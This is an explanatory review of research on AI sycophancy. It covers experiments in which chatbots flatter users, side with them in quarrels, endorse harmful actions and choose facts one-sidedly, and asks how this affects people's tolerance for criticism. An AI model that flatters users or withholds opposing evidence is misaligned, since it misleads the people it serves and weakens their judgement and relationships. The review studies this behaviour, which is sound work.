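Park and colleagues sent surveys to about 13 potential flatterers for each executive who had responded. At the average rates, an executive would hear roughly 50 exaggerated compliments and 45 insincere agreements a year, or nearly two pieces of flattery a week.

Regular users of an assistant could easily be flattered more often than the average executive. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of real conversations about personal guidance. At that rate, someone who had five such conversations a day would encounter it about 160 times a year. A writer whose assistant overpraised her drafts once a day would hear more than seven times as many exaggerated compliments as the average executive.

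Children may hear even more. In the 2014 home recordings, parents gave about 1.5 inflated compliments in five minutes of maths. At that rate, they would match the executive's yearly total in less than three hours, although parents presumably praise less when they aren't marking exercises on camera.

The source of the flattery may matter as much as the amount. Favourable press coverage was also associated with less change in strategy, but this link disappeared once Park et al. accounted for flattery from colleagues. They suggest that executives respect the judgement of other business leaders more than that of journalists. They also argue that people question a compliment less when they have heard it from several others. A writer's AI assistant is only one source, and she may or may not think it a good judge of fiction. If she respects its judgement no more than executives respect that of journalists,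 365 compliments from it could affect her less than 50 from novelists she admires.

On the other hand, the executives' flatterers kept passing on bad news, which an assistant that softens its criticism may leave out.

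## Can feeling validated make people more open to criticism?

People sometimes reject criticism because they have considered it and think it is wrong, and sometimes because accepting it would make them feel like a failure. Feeling secure should help in the second case. A writer who is sure of her worth, whatever happens to her novel, can more easily admit that its opening drags. On this view, an assistant that makes her feel understood and valued every day could raise her tolerance for criticism.

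A good deal of experimental evidence suggests that feeling validated can make people more open to criticism, although most of it comes from kinds of validation that differ from an AI assistant's flattery.

### Reflecting on what matters most

According to Claude Steele's 1988 self-affirmation theory, people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, so they can tolerate criticism or bad news in one area if they feel secure in another. *Can Self-affirmation Encourage HIV-Prevention* gives the example of a smoker who learns that smoking causes cancer. This threatens his view of himself as a sensible person, so he may tell himself that his own risk is low. If he first thinks about what a good parent he is, he has less need for that excuse.

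In experiments, self-affirmation usually means reflecting on a value one holds dear. Participants rank values such as religion, politics and beauty. Researchers then randomly assign each participant to reflect on either their top-ranked value or one they care little about. Everyone then reads the same unwelcome information, which in *Leveraging Self-Affirmation to Improve Behavior Change* was a document on the dangers of eating too few fruits and vegetables. The researchers ask participants whether they accept the information and intend to change, and sometimes check later whether they have changed.

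Telling people that their habits are harming them is a form of disconfirming feedback. Accepting the message is like believing criticism, and changing the habit is like using it. In *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change*, Epton, Harris and colleagues (2014) combined 144 tests of how self-affirmation affects people's responses to such messages. A second meta-analysis, *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), combined 16 studies, probably including some of the same ones.

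| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epton and colleagues | Accepting the message | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Epton and colleagues | Intending to change | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Epton and colleagues | Changing behaviour | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |
| *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* | Intending to change | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* | Changing behaviour | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.43 |

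All five averages favour self-affirmation, but the effects are small. Epton and colleagues found that the largest effect was on behaviour, which is slightly odd. If self-affirmation works by helping people accept a warning, its effect on behaviour should be smaller than its effect on acceptance, because many people who accept a warning never act on it. In the second meta-analysis, studies with larger effects on intentions did not have larger effects on behaviour. Self-affirmation may help people change in some way other than by lowering their defences, or the behavioural results may overstate the effect.

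Researchers have had trouble repeating some of the best-known results in schools, where studies usually measure grades. In 2017, Paul Hanselman and colleagues reported a large replication in a district where the same writing exercise had earlier helped students from minority groups. They found no benefit the second time and could not explain the difference. *Reconceptualizing Self-Affirmation With the Trigger and Channel Framework* (2018) attributes such variable results to three conditions: people need to be facing a threat, have the means to change, and receive the affirmation at the right time. A compliment from an assistant three months before an editor's letter is badly timed, though the writer could also turn to the assistant on the day the letter arrives.

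Where self-affirmation works, it doesn't make people agree with whatever they hear. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* describes an experiment in which young people read that they should get at least an hour of fairly vigorous exercise every day. Self-affirmation made those who were already quite active more sceptical of the message. They seem to have judged it by how reasonable it was for someone like them. A writer who reacted this way would accept that her opening drags but dismiss a careless remark about her genre, which is better than accepting both.

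### Being understood by someone who disagrees

Research on close relationships is a closer comparison to an assistant's validation than self-affirmation is, because the validation comes from someone else. Harry Reis, a psychologist at the University of Rochester, studies perceived partner responsiveness, the feeling that someone close understands and values you. In Science Trends' *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*, he describes three experiments from 2018 on whether this feeling makes people more intellectually humble, meaning more willing to recognise that their beliefs may be wrong.

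Reis and his colleagues made people feel more or less valued in two ways. Sometimes they asked participants to write about a time when someone close had been responsive or unresponsive. In a subtler version, they asked them to list either two or ten kind things a partner had done in the past week. Most people can easily think of two, but those asked for ten usually struggled, which could make them wonder how much their partner cared about them.

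People who felt more valued then flattered themselves less. Students rated themselves above the average student by a smaller margin on 23 traits, and adults claimed a smaller share of the credit for 26 household chores. In the third experiment, participants saw the answers to 13 trivia questions and said what they would have answered without seeing them. Those who felt valued were less inclined to claim they had known the answers all along.

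The account only describes comparisons between people who felt more valued and people who felt less valued. The difference may therefore have arisen because people who felt neglected boosted themselves to compensate. If so, extra warmth would do little for someone who already feels loved. The three experiments also didn't include criticism. In a two-week diary study, students said they were more open to opposing opinions on days when they felt understood and appreciated, but other people may also be nicer to students on days when the students are more open-minded.

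Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to Understand*, came closer to criticism by having people talk to someone who disagreed with them. In one of their four experiments, 195 Israelis gave their opinion of COVID-19 vaccination cards and then discussed it on Zoom for ten minutes with a research assistant who held the opposite view but never argued back. With half the participants, the assistant listened very well, keeping eye contact, showing interest and checking that she had understood. With the other half, she gave little response and seemed distracted at least once.

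People with the good listener felt much more connected to the assistant (d = 0.97) and said the conversation had made them think more deeply about the topic (d = 0.80). Their opinions also became slightly less extreme, moving 0.37 points towards the middle of a nine-point scale, while opinions in the other group didn't change significantly. The good listener validated speakers as people worth hearing but didn't endorse their opinions.

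But a listener who never argues gives the speaker no criticism to accept. *Listen for a change* describes a much larger field experiment that also tested persuasion. Trained canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser listened without judging and whether they told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant.

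The story reduced prejudice, and the effect was still there five weeks later. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder, but the story was just as persuasive without it. In Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds*, Roni Porat concluded that the role of listening in changing minds "may be more limited than previously thought". This is a serious problem for the case for validation, because listening had the effects that were supposed to make people easier to persuade, but they were no easier to persuade.

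Feeling understood might matter more when people hear criticism of themselves than when they hear an immigrant's story, and its effect might build up over several conversations. In a study by Thorson, Beck and colleagues (2025), 937 people had four guided conversations. The Social Interaction Lab (2024), which included a final measurement a month after the last conversation, reported that intellectual humility rose over time, especially among people who felt closer to their partner. A sycophantic AI may not offer the same benefit, since three weeks of using one produced no detectable change in users' intellectual humility.

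Part of the difference may come from what people think of their partner. Davis, Lemay and colleagues (2025), in *A Tri-Factor Model of Relationship-Specific Intellectual Humility*, studied 498 people and found that the same person is intellectually humbler in some relationships than in others. They linked this variation to respect and care as well as safety. A writer may feel safe with an assistant that praises everything but still not respect its opinion.

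### Criticism with high standards and reassurance

Critics can also include validation in the criticism itself. In 1999, Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross published experiments on how Black and white university students responded to criticism of their writing. Black students who received plain criticism were more likely than white students to suspect the reviewer of bias, and less motivated to continue. The difference disappeared when the reviewer added that he was applying high standards and believed the student could meet them. This worked better than softening the criticism with general praise for the work.

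*Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) tested the method in schools. Teachers wrote critical comments on seventh graders' essays, and the researchers randomly assigned some students to receive a message that stressed the teacher's high standards and belief in the student. The message made students more likely to hand in a revised essay in one experiment and improved the quality of their final drafts in another. Its effects were generally stronger for African American students, particularly those who distrusted their school.

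These are unusually good outcomes for research on criticism, since the students used the comments on real schoolwork. More surprisingly, according to the University of Texas at Austin, African American students who had received the respectful message had fewer disciplinary incidents the following year, and more of them were enrolled in college over five years later. But the Society for Research in Child Development calls the experiment a pilot with 88 students, both white and African American. If the groups were about equal, only about 22 African American students received the message, and a few students' decisions about college could change the result considerably. A modest immediate benefit has better support, since Fong and colleagues' meta-analysis also found that people were more motivated after criticism with this kind of reassurance than without it.

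According to Yeager and colleagues, the message works because it addresses a particular suspicion. A Black student with a white teacher may reasonably wonder whether harsh comments reflect prejudice. If the teacher explains that she criticises because she expects a lot, the student has less reason to reject what she says. Other people have different suspicions. For example, a novelist might think her editor dislikes her or wants a different kind of book.

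An assistant can't easily remove a writer's suspicion about her editor's motives. Telling her every day that it believes in her wouldn't show her why the editor criticizes her work. If it had called her last thirty drafts superb, its claim to have high standards wouldn't be very convincing either.

Reassurance can also be about the mistake itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that early attempts to make people humbler by pointing out the limits of their knowledge seemed to make them more defensive. More recent work suggests that showing people their mistakes can make them humbler if they also have a chance to affirm that it is all right to be wrong. An assistant could sincerely tell anyone that it is all right to be wrong, whatever the quality of their draft.

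### Four ways for an AI to answer

AI assistants often mix sympathy, advice and challenge in a single reply, which makes it hard to know what each contributes. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*. In March 2026, they randomly assigned 389 Chinese-reading adults, most aged 18 to 25, to one of four styles of feedback. DeepSeek drafted the feedback, and the researchers edited it.

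Each participant imagined one of four stressful events and a discouraging thought that might follow it. In one event, a teacher or fellow student asks for substantial revisions, and the thought is that the work must be poor and its author incompetent. Participants rated how believable the thought was, read one piece of feedback, and rated the thought again.

The neutral text contained general remarks about stressful thoughts. The empathetic text described being upset as understandable. The Socratic text consisted of questions about what evidence supported the thought and what else might explain the event. The integrated text began with sympathy, followed by a request for evidence. Participants then wrote a more balanced version of the thought, which two coders scored from 0 to 3 without knowing which text each person had read.

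| | Neutral (94 people) | Empathetic (98) | Socratic (96) | Integrated (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief in the thought | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Fall in negative feelings | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Acceptance of the feedback | 3.64 | 5.38 | 4.80 | 5.55 |
| Feeling pressured or lectured | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.41 | 2.84 |
| Quality of the new thought (0 to 3) | 1.40 | 1.80 | 2.02 | 2.34 |

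All rows except the last use seven-point scales. People accepted the empathetic text more readily than the Socratic one and felt better after it, but the Socratic text did more to make them reconsider. The integrated text had both advantages. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for people's earlier ratings and other differences, final belief in the thought was 0.24 points (about 0.3 standard deviations) lower with the integrated text than with the Socratic one.

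This is good evidence that sympathy doesn't have to weaken a challenge and can make it easier to accept. But of the two simpler texts, people accepted the empathetic one more readily even though it changed their minds less, so a developer who chose between them based on acceptance would have picked the less persuasive text.

Liu and colleagues didn't test the reverse order, so their experiment can't show whether the sympathy has to come first. The experiment also involved one short text about an imaginary event, and they took all the measurements straight afterwards.

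Its relevance to criticism is also limited because the thoughts being challenged were too negative, so anyone who gave in to the challenge ended up with a better opinion of herself. Even so, the Socratic text made people feel more pressured than any other text did. A writer has much more reason to resist when an editor challenges her overly high opinion of her work. Sympathy might then help more than it did here, or it might be far from enough.

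### Affirming the person or affirming the work

In these experiments, the helpful kinds of validation supported people's worth, feelings or potential, but not the claim or action in question. Thinking about one's children didn't imply that smoking was safe, the good listener still disagreed about vaccination cards, and the teacher still wanted a better essay. A sycophantic assistant often supports the claim or action itself. In Cheng and colleagues' work, for example, the models' responses supported users' side in quarrels, and the users became more certain that they had been right.

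The case for validation therefore depends on distinguishing affirming a person from affirming what they have said or done. *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* (Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues, 2008) provides the most useful test of this distinction. It studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing plan after bad news.

In one experiment, students played a company's finance chief and invested $10 million in one of its two divisions. Whichever they chose, they learned that it had done badly for five years. They then divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had just reflected on their most important value gave the failing division $8.6 million on average, while those who had reflected on their least important value gave it $12.6 million (d = 0.94). A third group, who had inherited the bad investment and so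 had nothing to defend, gave it $10.2 million. The experiment had only 56 students, so the true effect may well be much smaller.

In another experiment, 84 students hired someone who turned out to perform poorly. They also took unrelated tests, and some received invented praise supposedly based on the results. Praise for creativity made students less committed to the employee than no praise did, while praise for decision-making made them more committed. Sivanathan and colleagues explain that praise for creativity gave the students something else to feel good about, but praise for decision-making reminded them of the ability they had just failed to show.

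They also describe a 1997 experiment by Hart Blanton and colleagues with a similar result. The researchers induced participants to argue against funding for disabled students, which called their compassion into question. Praise for their creativity then made participants less inclined to justify what they had done, while praise for their compassion made them more inclined to.

Both experiments suggest that the effect of praise depends on whether it concerns the quality that the bad news has called into question. This is not quite the distinction between praising the person and praising the deed. The harmful praise told students that they had a general ability, not that they had hired the right candidate, so it was as much about the person as the helpful praise was. By this standard, "you're a gifted writer" is the wrong thing to say to someone whose editor has just criticised her prose, even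 though it sounds like support for her as a person.

This evidence has weaknesses too. When Sivanathan and colleagues asked 23 other students how relevant various traits were to the hiring decision, decision-making averaged 6.3 and creativity 5.5, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. If creativity was nearly as relevant, something else may explain why the two kinds of praise had opposite effects. However, the chief executives Park studied fit the pattern. Those whose colleagues flattered them about their strategic insight were slow to change failing strategies.

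It may be hard to find something suitable to affirm in a person who cares about one thing above all. *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs* notes that self-affirmation doesn't reduce a threat if the affirmed part of a person's identity matters less to them than the threatened part. Reflecting on her friendships may help a writer who publishes a story now and then take criticism of her work, but it will probably do less for one who has given up a career to write.

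General self-esteem might help more than any single compliment. Among students who filled in a self-esteem questionnaire after their bad investment, those with high self-esteem put $9.3 million into the failing division, compared with $11.5 million for those with low self-esteem. However, self-esteem was not randomly assigned. In Ayduk's mock interviews, people with higher self-esteem also had larger rises in blood pressure after criticism. People with high self-esteem may therefore be better able to act on bad news, even if they find it no less stressful.

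Suppose the writer pastes her editor's letter into a chat the evening it arrives. The assistant could say that such a letter would upset anyone and ask which of the three faults she can find in the manuscript. This reply would resemble Liu and colleagues' integrated feedback. It could instead tell her that she is a wonderful stylist, or that the editor has no feel for her genre. The first reply would probably make it easier for her to revise, and the other two might well make it harder. Assistants' flattery is mostly the less helpful kind, because it is usually about the user's work, which is what an editor criticises.

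## What does one flattering conversation with an AI change?

When an assistant tells the writer that her editor has no feel for the genre, it takes her side against someone who isn't there to answer. Cheng and colleagues studied how people respond when a chatbot does this in an everyday quarrel. They first measured how often language models take the user's side. Then, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans, they compared people whose AI supported them with people whose AI told them they were wrong.

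### How often language models take the user's side

The team gave 11 models three sets of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each already answered by an advice columnist or a Reddit user. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. The team chose only posts where readers had voted that the poster behaved badly. The third contained 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as lying about when the user had sent some documents.

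For the advice requests and the harmful actions, GPT-4o judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The team then calculated:

endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + rejecting replies)

Headlines reported that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, including for the Reddit disputes, where the human rate is 0% and a ratio would be impossible to calculate. Humans endorsed the action in 39% of the advice cases, so the models endorsed it in nearly 90%, more than twice as often. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took the figure to mean that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a person to agree, which would put the models'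 rate at about 58%.

The models sided with the user in 51% of the disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The formula leaves out replies that took no clear position. A typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, so the "nearly 90%" figure covers fewer than a third of its answers. Cheng and colleagues counted the remaining replies in several other ways and still found that models endorsed users' actions much more than humans did. They ran the models between March and August 2025, when some, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, were already old.

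### Three experiments with quarrels

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. Readers there had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had not. Half the participants read GPT-4o's supportive reply, and half read a version rewritten to say they were in the wrong. The participants then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how right their behaviour had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

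A second experiment, with 801 people, repeated this but told some of them that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The team told the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable.

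The table gives the estimated difference between people with a supportive AI and people with a critical one, in points on the rating scales.

| | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of using the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
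| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

The live-chat effect on people's feeling that they were in the right was d = 0.6, and the other live-chat effects were about 0.3, based on a rough conversion from the margins of error. These effects are respectable for one short conversation, but smaller than those in the imagined quarrels, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does and have already formed an opinion. A writer should likewise know more about her novel than a chatbot does and already have an opinion of it.

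In the live chats, people who talked to the supportive AI rated their willingness to make amends at about 4.4 out of 7, compared with about 4.9 for the others. The averages are less alarming than the differences between the groups, because most of the flattered participants had presumably not ruled out an apology.

It is also unclear who was right in those quarrels, because the researchers asked for ambiguous ones and heard only one side. The critical AI told all the participants that they had behaved unreasonably, though some may have behaved well. A participant who resisted that verdict could have been defensive or correct. It is clearer who was right in the imagined quarrels, since many readers had already judged them.

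Cheng's team also analysed the messages that participants wrote to the other person. Among people with the critical AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the supportive one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than answering a survey question about one. But this analysis was exploratory rather than preregistered, and the methods section includes such messages only for the imagined quarrels, where no apology went to a real person.

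### Why the support was persuasive

A friendlier tone didn't make the supportive replies more persuasive. People trusted a reply more and thought it better written if they believed a person wrote it, but it affected their view of the quarrel just as much if they believed an AI wrote it. So a writer who reminds herself that compliments come from an AI may be less protected from their influence than she thinks.

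In the experiment that varied the source, the supportive reply had more influence on people who considered their adviser objective, as many did. In written comments, participants called the flattering model "objective" and "fair", and according to Cheng and colleagues, they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical model.

The supportive AI was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their side of the quarrel. This may partly explain why people became surer of themselves, although *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* detected no effect on blame or perspective-taking in 1,099 people. If the omission does matter, an assistant could have a similar effect without praising anyone, by discussing the editor's letter without considering her reasons for what she wrote.

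### Political opinions and a better opinion of oneself

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured both opinions and self-image in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments, 3,285 people briefly discussed one of four political topics with chatbots based on four models. Some of the chatbots validated people's opinions and others challenged them.

People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them, while those who talked to a disagreeable one became less extreme and less certain. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy.

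For tolerance of criticism, the change in self-image is the more important result. Someone who argues about politics with an agreeable chatbot and comes away thinking she is cleverer has drawn a conclusion about her general ability from one conversation. Praise for her writing might likewise raise her opinion of her talent further above her editor's. Sedikides and Gregg point out that people have the most freedom to flatter themselves on vague traits, and intelligence and empathy are both vague. The abstract gives no effect sizes, however, and a brief conversation can't show whether people still felt cleverer a week later.

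Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts accounted for the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, while their validation accounted for people's enjoyment. This fits older research on feedback, in which leaving out information does more harm than adding compliments.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested the choice of evidence more directly. Their task comes from the psychologist Peter Wason, who in 1960 asked people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tested only examples that fitted this guess, such as 8, 10, 12, so they never discovered that any rising numbers would do. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule with a chatbot whose feedback either confirmed or contradicted their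 guesses, or with an ordinary GPT model.

The researchers measured how often people found the rule and how confident those people became. Another team, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), cites the results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* as evidence that AI may heighten confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. A writer has the same problem if she says "I think the pace is good" and her assistant responds by quoting only her three fastest pages.

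### People were influenced by critics they disliked

In the political experiments, participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. People often dismiss criticism by calling the critic biased. Yet the participants became less certain of their opinions after talking to the chatbot they considered biased.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. People who talked to the critical AI trusted it less and were less inclined to use it again than people who talked to the supportive one, but they also felt less in the right. Measuring only their opinions of the AI would have made them seem more closed to criticism than they were. Similarly, the writer might call her editor's letter unfair but still cut the opening a few days later.

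This is how people react to criticism without any earlier flattery. Both teams gave each person either flattery or criticism, so neither experiment can show whether people find a critic more biased just after being flattered.

### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

In an experiment published online in October 2026, Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people each pick a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one, or a popular one with its default settings. Lee (2026) describes the results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post written with the help of AI, but gives no effect sizes.

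People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as greater mental engagement.

Longer replies could mean that people were reconsidering their problem or that they were defending themselves, since rejecting a criticism may take more words than agreeing with it. Feeling that one has learned something is also weaker evidence than making a better decision, and Lee points out that the experiment didn't measure whether people made better decisions.

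People liked, enjoyed and engaged with the default chatbot about as much as the validating one, so it is a poor stand-in for a neutral adviser. If a study found no difference between flattered users and users of an ordinary assistant, the reason might be that both groups had been flattered.

### Flattered compared with whom?

Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared a flattering AI with a critical one, so the difference they measured includes the effect of being criticised as well as the effect of affirmation. We can therefore infer little from its size about the effect of flattery alone, which a comparison with a neutral AI would measure.

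The percentages in the paper suggest that people in the live chats rated themselves in the right at about 5.2 out of 7 with the supportive AI and 4.2 with the critical one. If people who hadn't talked to any AI would have averaged 4.3, then flattery raised the rating by 0.9 and criticism lowered it by only 0.1. But if they would have averaged 5.1, nearly the whole difference came from the criticism. The second possibility is plausible because people often feel that they are in the right in their own quarrels. It would mean that flattery leaves people about as sure of themselves as they were before, and that the harm comes from not being challenged.

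The team considered a neutral comparison but found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. For example, if you tell a friend what you said to your sister and he replies with tips for the next family dinner, you will probably assume he thinks you did nothing wrong.

Including a group that uses no AI avoids this difficulty. Conlon and Schwardmann did this in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, and what the stock market will do. Each person faced ten of them. For each one, they read about the decision, said which way they were leaning, and then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their final choice.

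The ordinary chatbot in this experiment was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and its replies were more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, 82% predicted that the AI would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

Chatting with the AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Suppose that, without AI, people who lean towards generosity give a stranger $50 on average and people who lean the other way give $20. The chats narrowed gaps like this $30 one by an average of 0.22 standard deviations across the tasks. A version of the chatbot that researchers had told to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but it didn't make the gap detectably wider than it was among people who had used no AI.

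Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chatbot despite its slant. Opinions moved closer together when it gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more facts, and people who used the ordinary version did slightly better on questions with a correct answer. Someone asking about a quarrel may learn much less, because all the chatbot's information about the other person comes from the user. An assistant that has a user's whole manuscript can teach more, if it mentions what it finds.

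The decisions were also impersonal. Someone leaning towards shares who hears a good case for bonds hasn't learned anything unpleasant about herself. A person can easily be open-minded about an investment but stubborn about whether she was rude to her sister, so the experiment gives only modest reassurance about how people take criticism of their character or work.

### Do people learn to discount flattery?

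Conlon and Schwardmann also offer a theory in which users who expect a chatbot to flatter them can discount the flattery and keep the information. The chatbot would then mislead them only when it was more sycophantic than they were used to, or when they didn't realise it was flattering them.

People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users, as the theory predicts. This is encouraging for anyone worried about years of flattery, because experience might make people harder to fool. But nobody assigned these people to use AI weekly, so they may already have been better at spotting a slant, or more willing to take advice from a machine.

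To discount praise, people also need some idea of how exaggerated it is. A writer can learn that her AI assistant's "superb" means "competent" if she sometimes shows the same pages to an editor and compares the responses. If the assistant is her only reader, she may know that it exaggerates but not whether her chapter is good.

The experiment's results on demand are also less worrying. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. People preferred flattery in the other experiments, but those mostly compared a flattering chatbot with one that opposed the user, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with an even more flattering one. People may already get about as much validation from chatbots as they like. They may also care less about validation when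 money is at stake than when they are upset with a partner.

### From these results to the four kinds of tolerance

None of these experiments had an AI flatter participants and then another person criticise them, so none tested spillover directly. Their outcomes still relate to the four parts of tolerance for criticism, though some only loosely.

| Part of tolerance | Nearest outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
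| Seeking | Choice of chatbot, or wish to use it again | People mostly preferred a flattering chatbot to a challenging one |
| Believing | Feeling in the right, certainty, rating of oneself | All higher after flattery than after a challenge |
| Bearing | Enjoyment of the conversation | Higher with validation |
| Using | Willingness to make amends | Lower after flattery than after criticism |
| Using | Final decisions | Less tied to initial leanings than with no AI |

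The evidence on seeking feedback is about which AI people like, and a writer can enjoy a flattering assistant while still paying an editor to be strict. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried three systems, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. That is well above the third expected by chance, but nearly half chose one of the other two.

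The most evidence is on beliefs, and the results agree whenever studies compare a flattering AI with a critic. But these ratings measure how people felt after one conversation, not how they took criticism in the next.

The results provide almost no evidence about how well people tolerate criticism. Enjoying a pleasant conversation is different from staying calm when criticized, and the outcomes in the table don't include shame, anger or how long people took to recover. They therefore don't show how criticism affects mood, which is what someone worried about fragile users would want to know.

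The two results on how people use criticism differ because one team compared flattery with blame and the other compared it with no conversation. Both results can be true, since a sycophantic chatbot that mentions a few objections may be better than no adviser and still much worse than a candid one.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's chats, even a sycophantic chatbot raised some arguments against the user's leaning. The researchers could therefore test whether flattery makes critical information easier to accept, and they found no evidence that it does. Liu and colleagues' more encouraging result came from sympathy rather than flattery. Telling the writer that her plan is excellent before listing its problems may not help her take the problems seriously.

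## What changed in people who talked to a flattering AI for weeks?

In early 2026, 1,364 American adults took part in a three-week experiment on flattering AI. Lujain Ibrahim, who also led the research on warm models, and her colleagues report this experiment and four shorter studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The five preregistered studies had 3,075 participants in total, who all thought about personal problems they might want advice on.

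The main outcomes included several things that could affect how people react to criticism, such as how highly they rated themselves, how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, and whether they preferred advice from a chatbot or from people close to them. Reactions to criticism were not a main outcome.

### Three chatbots from one model

The team built three chatbots from the same version of GPT-4o. They told the sycophantic one to agree with users and support their views. Language models tend to flatter even without such an instruction, so for the neutral chatbot, the team had GPT-4o draft each reply with no instruction about taking sides, then used a second call to a language model to remove any remaining validation. The challenging chatbot had the neutral one's instructions plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in the user's reasoning.

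All three had the same instructions on tone and style, so the comparison is fairer than one between a warm, flattering AI and a cold, critical one. Still, removing every validating phrase may have removed some kindness along with the flattery.

The neutral chatbot also provides the comparison missing from Cheng's experiments. Participants could still have taken its replies as quiet approval, but Ibrahim's team asked them how much their chatbot had validated them, openly and by implication, and how much it had challenged them. These ratings and an analysis of the conversations confirmed that the three chatbots differed as intended.

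### What people expect from a friend afterwards

In the first study, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on. Some then rated how important different kinds of support would be from someone close to them, and others rated the same kinds of support from an AI. People cared much more about emotional support (care and understanding) from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77), and also about esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths, d = 0.64). They valued information about equally from either source.

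Another 391 people discussed their situation with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for esteem support (d = 0.73) and emotional support (d = 0.54), but found it no more informative. People mainly want those two kinds of support from their friends, and want information from an AI.

In the third study, 592 people each named a friend, relative or partner they would normally consult, talked to one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

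The team didn't observe these later conversations, so people may have misjudged how much effort the conversations would take. Still, the second result suggests that flattery could reduce the criticism people hear without making them more sensitive to it. A writer who spends the evening discussing her opening with an assistant may see no reason to call a friend, who might have told her that neither the opening nor the ending works.

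### Three weeks of advice

In the longest study, the team randomly assigned people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The team chose topics in which people were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because validation could do harm there. Each conversation lasted 7 to 20 turns, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier ones. In the chatbot groups, 84.3% of people completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between conditions.

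Twelve sycophantic conversations in three weeks is slightly more than a person would have if they asked an AI for personal guidance five times a day and it was sycophantic at the rate Anthropic found.

The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. The intervals are rough estimates that assume four equal groups of about 340 people, which gives:

95% confidence interval ≈ d ± 1.96 × √(2/340) ≈ d ± 0.15

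| Outcome | Sycophantic minus neutral (d) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for advice from AI over close others | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | −0.35 to −0.05 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | −0.23 to 0.07 |
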